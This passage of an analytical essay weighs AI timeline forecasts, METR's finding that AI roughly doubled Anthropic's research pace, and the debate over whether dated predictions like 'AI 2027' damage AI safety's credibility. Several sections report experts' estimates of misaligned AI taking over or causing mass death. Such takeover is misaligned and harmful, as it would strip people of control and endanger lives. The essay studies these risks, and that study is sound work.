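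Small changes in the inputs shift the predicted date considerably. If the speedup from AI doubles every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after a correction for one unusually strong model, the date is November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in a METR study, the speedup has much further to grow and the date moves to May 2029. METR thought its study underestimated the effect, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

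Kokotajlo's median had moved two years earlier in about seven months, after moving later during 2025. Critics could fairly ask how much anyone should rely on a date that moves so far, though the authors had never claimed to know it precisely. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Forecasters who take new evidence seriously should sometimes move their dates. They should worry if they always move them in the same direction, but this team has moved its dates both earlier and later.

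### METR's visit to Anthropic

The biggest change came in November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a few METR researchers spent 11 weeks, ending in October, investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They studied internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain this speedup, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself.

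Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need computers too. In a simple model where researchers' work and experiments matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times.

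New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guessed that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff put the figure at about 12. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The agreement between ten and 12 is encouraging for her argument, but her estimate has a wide range and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's own result is also uncertain. Its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative,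 saying that it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check that evidence.

In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast, which calculated that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). That put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August they had estimated that events were moving only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The two figures can both be true because the August one averages many quantities, while the November one covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right and replaces the 2, the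 same calculation gives about 1.3.

Before the METR report, Kokotajlo expected AI able to replace the best human researchers sooner than his colleagues did, but he gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. After the report, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

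The team checked the first forecast in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending a graph of how much of its research Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI helped them pointed to the middle of 2028. The team's main computer model gave February 2027 when they kept only runs that matched the new speed, and a later date when the runs also had to match a slower speed in May. Most of these results depend on evidence from one company, so they support each other less than independent results would.

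The METR result was also a failure for the team's model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The team acknowledged the failure but had not yet worked out its cause. Correcting the error makes the danger look closer, so nobody will accuse them of crying wolf, but the error is still a reason to be less confident in the replacement forecast. They wrote the post quickly and warned that it might contain mistakes.

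Others who take the danger seriously were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive in 2027 at a little below 50%. He worried that some people now expected full superintelligence that year, but he thought many of them were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

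### The warnings of autumn 2026

Few people outside the field are interested in forecasts about automated research, but in September 2026 insiders began to predict when AI could kill people. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

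Coxon's claim was mainly about what his colleagues believed, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, soon replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Days later, Amodei published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development. He warned that AI could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months, as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

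The warnings became more urgent after the METR report. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Shlegeris's list of how this might happen: people could be dead, enslaved, or suffering the side effects of AI misbehaviour, such as a major war or the release of a biological weapon.

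Paul Christiano is harder to dismiss as an outsider. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. In three lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defined a takeover as AI systems being in charge in the sense that humans are now, with people who wanted to stop them as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

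In a podcast interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), Paul Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slowed development. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his estimate for takeover within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. A steady risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% in that time, so he must expect the risk to be higher without those steps, or to grow.

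These figures describe different events. Hubinger's is more than 10% for human extinction within ten years, or more than about 1% a year if spread evenly. Christiano's 10% is for a takeover in a single year, and some or even most people might survive it. Shlegeris's 20% covers the widest range of outcomes and could be the hardest to judge. If a war broke out in 2027, people would have to decide whether misaligned AI had caused it.

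Journalists and critics blurred the differences further. Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. That claim names no date and requires only that AI be a likelier cause of death than any other single cause, such as heart disease. Wells's subtitle turned it into a prediction that AI would probably kill most of us. Wennerberg asked how anyone could stay calm while believing in a 10–50% chance of extinction next year, which neither Hubinger nor Shlegeris had said. In 1976, people in Los Angeles similarly distorted Whitcomb's earthquake statement by turning a year of risk into a single month.

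### What the sceptics answered

Two days after the resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus defended Coxon against attacks on his character and accepted that he was in a position to describe what staff at the two companies thought, but saw no reason to believe that AI researchers know much about war or how the world works. Marcus accepted that superintelligence would presumably come eventually. But he argued that even if it wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every last person, and he had never seen a convincing account.

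This is a serious objection to forecasts of extinction, because people are numerous, spread out and adaptable. It is weaker against Christiano, who described a loss of control that many people might survive, and against Shlegeris, whose 20% includes disasters far short of extinction. Marcus also complained that a decade of talk about doom had brought AI companies more investment and power. That could well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings were accurate.

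His title also forecast that AI will not kill all humans by 2030. That will very probably prove right, but humanity would survive the decade nine times out of ten even if Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction were exactly correct. By the updating rule described earlier, someone who began equally confident in that figure and in a sceptic's 1% should still have 48% confidence in Hubinger's after ten years without extinction. Survival until 2030 would therefore do almost nothing to settle the dispute.

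Carl Franzen, writing for VentureBeat, worried less about AI killing humanity than about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. The disagreement is partly about priorities, since both dangers could be real. Wennerberg believed the researchers were sincere and was puzzled that they sounded so calm, but he did not try to judge whether the forecasts were right.

The one-year warnings will be easier to check, but the results will not settle much either. After a year without a takeover, the same reader's confidence should fall from 50% to 48% in Christiano and to 45% in Shlegeris. Confidence in Christiano should fall further, to about a third, if companies take no proactive steps and nothing has happened by November 2029, when his three-year forecast ends. This assumes that the sceptic gave 3%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about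 10%* that Christiano is urging companies to take such steps, and he wants them to stop work on better algorithms immediately. If they do take such steps, his three-year forecast will no longer apply.

### Where the forecasts stood in December 2026

The table lists the main forecasts in order. "Open" means that the date had not arrived and the event had not happened.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Probability | When people can judge it | Status in December 2026 |
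|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simon** | 1965 | Machines can do any human work | None given | 1985 | Failed |
| **Good** | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine this century | Above 50% | End of 2000 | Did not happen |
| **Minsky** | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | None given | 1978 | Failed |
| **Yudkowsky** | About 1999 | Nanotechnology arrives and probably wipes out humanity | "Probably", no figure | 2010 for its arrival | Failed |
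| **Yudkowsky** | 2001 | Self-improving AI takes off | None given | 2020 | Failed |
| **Amodei** | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | None given | September 2025 | Failed for code in general |
| **Authors of *AI 2027*** | April 2025 | Superhuman programming by 2027 | At least 20% each | End of 2027 | Open |
| **Krishnan** | August 2025 | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" | None given | Depends on "imminent" | Premature for 2027 |
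| **Clark** | August 2025 | Companies can build very powerful AI | None given | End of 2026 | Open, due this month |
| **Coxon** | September 2026 | AI could kill everyone | None given | End of the decade | Open |
| **Hubinger** | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | September 2036 | Open |
| **Amodei** | September 2026 | AI could take over the internet | None given | September 2027 | Open |
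| **Lifland and colleagues** | November 2026 | AI can replace the best AI researchers, without a deliberate slowdown | "Likely" | End of 2027 | Open |
| **Lifland and colleagues** | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% | End of 2027 | Open |
| **Shlegeris** | November 2026 | Misaligned AI prevents normal life | About 20% | November 2027 | Open |
| **Christiano** | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if nothing slows development | About 1 in 3 | November 2027 | Open |
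| **Christiano** | November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% | November 2027 | Open |
| **Christiano** | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% | November 2029 | Open |

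## The argument that dated predictions cost AI safety its credibility

Several forecasts predict powerful or dangerous AI by the end of 2027. Some of the people most worried about that deadline agree with the forecasters that AI could be catastrophic. They fear that if the predicted events don't happen by then, everyone who has warned of catastrophe will lose credibility.

For a December 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. He introduced the article in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post on his newsletter Obsolete. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told him that some advocates' aggressive dates for AGI could set them up for a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". She thought it would be unfair to stop listening to someone who had given only a 20% chance, but she expected a serious loss of credibility,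 even for people who had never said that AGI was close. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, expected that if life still looked normal in 2027, people would feel that the whole case for concern had failed.

Krueger had raised the general problem years earlier. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed ways people could lose the ability to discuss extinction risk sensibly. One was alarmism, because a cry-wolf effect could make the whole subject seem inflammatory if too many concerns turned out to be unreasonable. They cited Breznitz's experiments on this point. They also worried that the subject would become partisan or associated with science fiction.

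Yudkowsky (2025) was harsher in the comments on his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he wrote that the title *AI 2027* was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought its authors had made short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people, and he compared swapping AGI dates to swapping astrological signs.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus also feared a boy-who-cried-wolf situation when true AGI arrives. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thought the dates were far too early as well as unwise.

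Their shared argument has six steps:

1. People hear a named year as a prediction.
2. If the year is quiet, they count the prediction as a failure.
3. The failure lowers their trust in whoever made it.
4. They also come to distrust people who warned of the same danger without naming a date.
5. Because of this distrust, voters, companies and governments do less to prevent the danger.
6. The harm this does is greater than the good that came from naming the year.

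Each of the six steps sounds plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%.

### How people hear a named year

There is good evidence that even careful readers turn scenarios into predictions. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writes that *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, assert that superintelligent AI "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". But one of the two endings of *AI 2027* avoids the catastrophe, and the book's title is a conditional warning without a date.

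Other readers described *AI 2027* correctly. In The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), Matteo Wong called it a hypothetical scenario for how AI "could become all-powerful by 2027". But the philosopher Toby Ord thinks people often take in a single year and ignore the range of uncertainty around it. This is one of 14 frequent errors he lists in the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

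Kokotajlo argues that his team did state its uncertainty. He told Lovely that the first page of *AI 2027* had said the team's own timelines were somewhat longer, and complained that critics made the team sound more confident than it was. Another team member told Yudkowsky that the scenario was "obviously not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027". This answers anyone grading the forecast well, but it does little to refute the claim about audiences. Kokotajlo also said the team had expected critics to declare it discredited in 2028, so he evidently doubted that a statement on the first page would protect it.

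The misunderstanding could badly damage a forecaster's credibility. By the updating rule described earlier, someone who starts with 50% confidence in a forecaster will drop to 45% after a failed 20% forecast, but to 9% if they misremember that forecast as 90%.

People also attribute predictions to AI safety advocates who never made them. In early 2025 Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, examined several accusations that advocates had cried wolf, and found that none cited a specific prediction of catastrophe that had failed. Some critics instead cited calls for regulation, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause, which contained no prediction of disaster by a particular date. Others accused Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI. In 2023 he had expected AI smarter than people within five to 20 years, so nobody can say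 he was wrong until 2043.

Yudkowsky did not regard himself as a timeline forecaster, but he has also been held to dates. One person replying to him in the 2025 discussion noted that he had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. He had also suggested in a December 2022 tweet that children conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. The commenter inferred from this that his median year was 2028. Readers who want a date can infer one from remarks like these, so leaving the year out of a title would reduce the risk of being held to a date but not remove it.

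### What would count as failure in 2027

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, thought *AI 2027* placed events too early but told Kokotajlo not to worry much about the title. He argued that people will forgive the early date if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still expects it to remain a "normal technology". If it hasn't, he argued, calling the scenario *AI 2029* would not have helped.

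The first half of his argument looks stronger now than when he made it in December 2025. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes an uneventful 2027 less likely, even if AI able to replace the best researchers does not arrive until 2028 or 2029. People who have watched AI transform their work are unlikely to conclude that the forecasts were baseless.

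The second half is less convincing. If AI stalled in 2027, a title with 2029 in it would leave two more years before anyone could say the date had passed. Critics might still declare the forecast a failure early, as they did when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, but they would have a weaker case. Politics could also change a lot in those two years.

Barak's argument concerns what AI can do, but a year of spectacular progress could still count against a warning about what AI will do to people. Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount AI safety advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. If every harmless release counts as a false alarm, faster progress produces more false alarms. If AGI arrives in 2027 and nobody dies, people could trust its forecasters more on when AI will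 become powerful but less on whether it is dangerous. *AI 2027* places its catastrophe in 2030, but people who remember only the title may think it predicted one in 2027.

Even experts' predicted dates depend heavily on which event they are asked about. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of Swedish public opinion, cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Together they gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, at lower cost, by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later. A public that has not agreed on what AGI means could disagree just as widely about whether a forecast has failed.

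### Whether the forecasters would lose trust

Laboratory games and surveys about tornadoes suggest that false alarms reduce trust, but usually not by much. A failed prediction that AI catastrophe would happen by a certain date could do more damage, because critics would keep repeating it.

One participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a LessWrong discussion, predicted that the AI risk movement could lose a lot of credibility if large language models did not become superintelligent. They thought this loss would be justified, even though the danger could still be real 5 or 15 years later. But they doubted that credibility works this way, because failed predictions don't seem to reduce it in many other fields.

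Campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the 1960s and still get a hearing, though no nuclear war has happened. The environmental movement survived failed predictions of mass starvation. These examples are poor evidence that failed predictions are harmless, because movements that collapsed after one are harder to remember. Everyone can also see that nuclear weapons exist and temperatures are rising, whatever the campaigners got wrong.

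Critics can lose credibility too. At the start of 2026, The Argument, an American magazine, reviewed people's 2025 predictions about AI and found that many had done very badly. It criticised people whose hatred of AI had led them to conclude that it would have little economic effect, as well as those who expected it to make everyone richer as smoothly as the internet had. Kokotajlo complained to Lovely that most of his team's critics had made no predictions of their own. A forecaster who publishes a date may therefore look worse in 2028 than a critic who gave none, even if the critic understood AI less well.

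Hastings-Woodhouse's broader argument is that fear of AI differs from earlier technological panics. Victorians feared that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear electric cables after several fatal accidents, but she found no sign that credible people had expected either technology to end the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists explained why it would not. Many leading experts are worried about AI, she argues, and there is no comparable consensus that it is safe.

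This is a strong reply to people who say that every new technology has frightened someone. It is a weaker defence of experts who name dates, because a distinguished scientist can still be badly wrong about timing, as Paul Ehrlich was about famine.

Her search for failed predictions was also limited. She asked people on Twitter for examples, but fewer than 10,000 saw the request and, as she acknowledged, her followers mostly shared her views. She was writing before *AI 2027* came out. Far more people have now made dated predictions about AI, so critics will have more predictions to cite when those dates pass. She also wrote that if AI able to disempower humanity does not appear within ten years, it will be fair to say that her own side, the AI safety community, cried wolf.

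### The charge that the warnings are marketing

A failed warning damages its author's reputation more if people think it was a lie. Some critics already think that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Jones (2026) calls this "criti-hype", which means promoting a technology by criticising it in exaggerated terms. His article *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, responds to Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, two researchers who warned in September that AI could kill everyone.

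Jones compared their warnings with Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years and Mark Zuckerberg's claim that people would soon live much of their lives in the metaverse. He also objected that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. That objection was too strong, and a month later METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with the research.

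The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a broader version of the charge. They told KQED, a public broadcaster in California, that people who promote AI and people who fear it are two sides of the same coin. Both groups treat the technology as far more powerful than Bender and Hanna think it is, so both help create the excitement that attracts investors, even if they are sincere.

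*Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the accusation of dishonesty by arguing that the founders' fears appear genuine in private conversations and older statements. It also notes that the technology industry opposed SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has played down the risk of extinction as his company has grown. If talk of extinction were good advertising, a growing company would have little reason to tone it down.

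The charge of hyping AI for profit fits some people much less well than others. Most of *AI 2027*'s main authors had never worked for a company trying to build AGI. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but a commenter on *AI 2027 response followup* who knew him before he joined recalled that he held similar views then. He was also willing to give up millions of dollars in OpenAI shares on a matter of principle, which makes it unlikely that he was trying to profit from hype. Coxon gave up his job. The public has less reason to believe that a warning is disinterested when it comes from an executive who sells AI.

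The forecasters' sincerity does not make their forecasts accurate, but doubts about it will affect how people react if 2027 passes without a catastrophe. People who already suspect a trick will see the uneventful year as confirmation, and the forecasters' explanation that they had given only a probability may sound like another trick.

Marcus's criticism doesn't depend on dishonesty either. He thinks people who warned that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that AI was critical to the nation's survival. This harm is serious, but it comes from people believing the warnings too much rather than dismissing them. Both could happen in sequence if governments race to acquire AI because they believe it will soon be powerful, then ignore the next warning because it wasn't. But the two harms must involve different audiences or different dates, since the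 same official can't be alarmed by a forecast and dismiss it at the same time.

### Distrust of people who named no date

Toner's fear that distrust will spread is the most distinctive part of the argument. If only *AI 2027* lost credibility, other people could carry on warning about AI. Krueger told Lovely that when he talks to people about safety, they often assume he expects dangerous AI very soon, although his case doesn't depend on it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likewise told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

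Critics treat the forecasters as one group. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of "the doomer community" have almost all been wrong. Members of a community can make different forecasts, so judging them together counts one member's failure against another who disagreed. Jones's list went further by including technology executives' failed promises about spam and Mars. But both writers were already critical, and may have grouped people together because it suited their argument. The public may distinguish between these people, or may not know who any of them are.

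The camps are also closer together than they used to be. In the first post on her Substack newsletter, in April 2025, Toner recalled that a 2016 essay had used 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. She told Lovely that most estimates now run from the next few years to about 20 years. The difference between 2027 and 2045 is enormous to a specialist, but someone who hears only that AGI is coming may not notice that forecasters who give those dates disagree.

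Prominent people could limit the spread by saying publicly that AI could kill everyone but that it will probably take longer than others expect. The commenter in the LessWrong discussion about the AI risk movement wanted this so that someone would still have credibility if the early dates turned out to be wrong. It could work, since the seismologists around Memphis who rejected Browning's prediction in 1990 seem to have kept people there calmer. But it would not help if the early dates proved right, and the people who had called them too early would then have to explain their mistake.

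Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, faces a similar problem because it has put much of its money and talent into AI safety. One member, replying to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, agreed that others had exaggerated how close AGI was and would lose some credibility. But they pointed out that if 76% of experts think current methods are unlikely to produce AGI, most of those experts could still give it a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify the work. They wished the movement were bigger and broader so that it could hedge more.

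AI safety advocates may also lose credibility without predicting a date, by setting a threshold for danger too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10^23 calculations, on the grounds that they could pose an existential risk if they pursued badly wrong goals. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that companies had already released models above that level without disaster. She considered the proposal a mistake that contributed to the cry-wolf effect, although it was not a prediction.

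### Whether less trust would mean less action

Lost trust matters here mainly if it makes people less willing to prevent a catastrophe. Marcus and Jones don't fit the argument well, because both distrust the loudest warnings but still want more done about AI. Marcus says society should work much harder on AI safety even if AGI is 10 to 20 years away. Jones wants companies to reveal more about their models, and cites a survey in which 89% of the public supported regulation.

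Distrust could still change what people demand. Jones accepts that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack infrastructure, but he dismisses predictions of extinction and also worries about copyright and bias. A law that satisfied him might do nothing to slow the development of superintelligence. For someone who fears extinction, a public that turns to other problems may be nearly as bad as one that stops caring.

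The closest thing to a real example is the reaction to GPT-5. People Lovely interviewed worried that Washington would abandon useful policies because AI had briefly failed to live up to the hype. Two White House advisers did say that predictions of imminent AGI had failed, but both already opposed much of what safety advocates wanted, and the disappointing model gave them a good argument. It is hard to say whether that argument changed anyone's vote, and California passed its AI safety law, SB 53, the month after GPT-5's release.

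Polls show that people were uneasy about AI well before *AI 2027* came out. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on AIMS, a repeated, nationally representative survey of American adults. People saw AI as more threatening in 2023 than in 2021, and more of them wanted to ban technologies that could make it sentient. According to Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% thought in 2023 that AI was developing too fast and only 2.5% too slowly. The median respondent also expected AI to become generally capable, and then superhuman, fairly soon. Many people therefore held short timelines, whether or not they had heard any from experts.

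Local officials' views shifted in the same direction. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Support for regulating AI grew among Republicans over that year, while Democrats already supported it more strongly in 2022.

None of these surveys measured whether people trusted those who warn about AI. Pew Research Center came a little closer by asking Americans how others describe the technology. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science research, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that 36% thought people described AI about right. But those descriptions come from advertisers and journalists as well as people who fear AI. Several respondents, answering in their own words, mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which suggests that Critch and Krueger were right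 to worry about science fiction.

Even a good yearly measure of trust could not isolate the effect of a failed prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys of local officials, and several prominent warnings about AI followed in early 2023. Either could have changed the officials' minds. A fall in trust during 2028 might follow from a quiet 2027, a stock market crash, an election campaign or chatbots that people had come to like. Steady trust would not prove that the failed prediction had done no harm, because rapid progress in AI might have raised trust by as much as the failure lowered it. Everyone will have lived through the same 2027, so there will be no comparison group for whom the prediction had not failed.

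Researchers could test whether dated predictions reduce trust by running an experiment in January 2028. They could remind a random half of their respondents about forecasts for 2027, then ask everyone how much they trust people who warn about AI. This would measure the effect of the reminder, not of the forecasts alone. But if most of the public has forgotten the forecasts by then, the damage would happen through critics reminding them.

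### What a named year gains

*AI 2027* reached people whom a more cautious document might not have. Wong reported in The Atlantic that Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Wong also thought that long, detailed reports were harder to dismiss than the slogans of earlier years. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that an estimate like this one can be worth making for outreach, but mainly argues that small changes in a forecast rarely affect what anyone should do, and that a plan which depends on them is probably too fragile.

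It is hard to know how much of this attention came from the year and how much from the quality of the story. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested the simpler idea that a near date makes people more willing to act. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace people in many jobs, from software engineering to nursing, with the year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group read no timeline.

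The nearer dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. When the researchers combined the three forecasts, they found that reading any of them made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but no more supportive of these policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggested that people may have found that forecast more credible than one of imminent disruption.

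That explanation is untested, because the experiment did not measure how credible people found the forecasts. The result also doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one. With roughly 600 people in each group, one forecast's effect could be statistically significant and another's fall just short, even if the two effects were almost the same size.

The larger limitation is that the experiment concerned jobs. Someone who is unconcerned about losing a job in 2026 might react differently to the prospect of dying in 2030, and would want a policy other than retraining. A few paragraphs in a survey are also a weak substitute for a long scenario that a vice president reads. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a closer deadline necessarily produces more political support.

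This result also weakens the case against dated predictions. If people did not support more action when they heard that AI would transform work by 2026, they may not support less when that forecast fails. The researchers could check part of this by surveying the same people again in 2027 to see whether those who read about 2026 trust experts less than those who read about 2060. Many will have forgotten what they read, which would also be useful to know.

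Leaving out the date also has a drawback. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, called the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unfalsifiable. A warning with no deadline can't miss it, so it can't earn trust by coming true on time either. Kokotajlo told Lovely that people should state their uncertainty specifically enough to be proved wrong. His team will get the blame if it is wrong about 2027, but it will also deserve more credit than people who said only that AGI was coming eventually.

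Yudkowsky's own post shows how much harm an overly distant date can do. He accused Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, of relying on timelines that were too long. In 2020 one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, published a median of 2050 for AI that would transform the economy. Some people who replied to Yudkowsky said that many staff had expected AI sooner and had given extra money to projects that would matter in that case. If Yudkowsky is right, however, a forecast that seemed safely moderate led Open Philanthropy to prepare too slowly.

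Whether naming 2027 did more good than harm depends partly on how likely the danger was to come early. Suppose the title raised the chance that governments would be ready by four percentage points if the danger came by the end of 2027, and lowered it by two points if the danger came later. Naming the year would then have been worthwhile if the chance of early danger was more than one in three. The team's own estimates for superhuman programming by 2027 ranged from at least 20% to nearly 50%, so under these invented figures its members could reasonably have disagreed about the title. The team's forecast in November 2026 strengthens the case for naming a near date, but better evidence about either of the title's assumed effects could easily reverse that.

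The authors may also weigh the benefits and costs differently from everyone else in AI safety, because they got the attention while other advocates will share any loss of trust. This is what Yudkowsky meant by gains at the expense of more cooperative people. It gives forecasters a reason to choose a striking year even when the field would be better off without one. Yudkowsky had not complained before publication because he expected to be ignored. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have made a mistake.

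Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had some influence on *AI 2027*, rejected the idea that forecasters should keep quiet to protect their reputations. He argued that people who believe AI will arrive that soon should say so loudly, so that others can respond with suitable urgency and the forecasters "can stand corrected when it doesn't happen". A field that hid its real expectations would deserve to lose trust if anyone found out.

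His argument is a good defence of publishing the forecast but a weaker defence of its title. Most of the forecast's authors thought in 2025 that the decisive events would probably come after 2027, so a title that matched their beliefs would have named a later year or no year. Kokotajlo's first choice had been *What 2027 Looks Like*, and he had also argued for *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. In hindsight, he thought only the second would have been better than *AI 2027*, though its proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, also included the year.

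## Ways to warn without resting on one deadline

If *AI 2027* had been called *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, critics would have had no specific year to check it against, but it also could not have earned credit for getting the year right. A forecaster who leaves out the date needs some other way to test the warning against events.

### What a warning loses without a date

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030" is falsifiable, because finding anyone alive in 2031 would contradict it. However long people survive, "AI will kill everyone one day" could still come true, so it is not falsifiable.

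Vague wording can do as much harm as a missing date. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s, after seeing how specialists reacted to Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet reforms. Hardly any had expected them, but liberals and conservatives alike explained them in ways that left their own theories intact. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner argue that forecasters should define the event, set a time limit and use numbers. They describe a 1951 American intelligence report that warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

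Some of the AI warnings of autumn 2026 are vague in this way even though they include dates. Amodei warned that AI *could* take over the internet, and Coxon warned that it *could* kill everyone. If neither disaster happens, people can still say that it could have.

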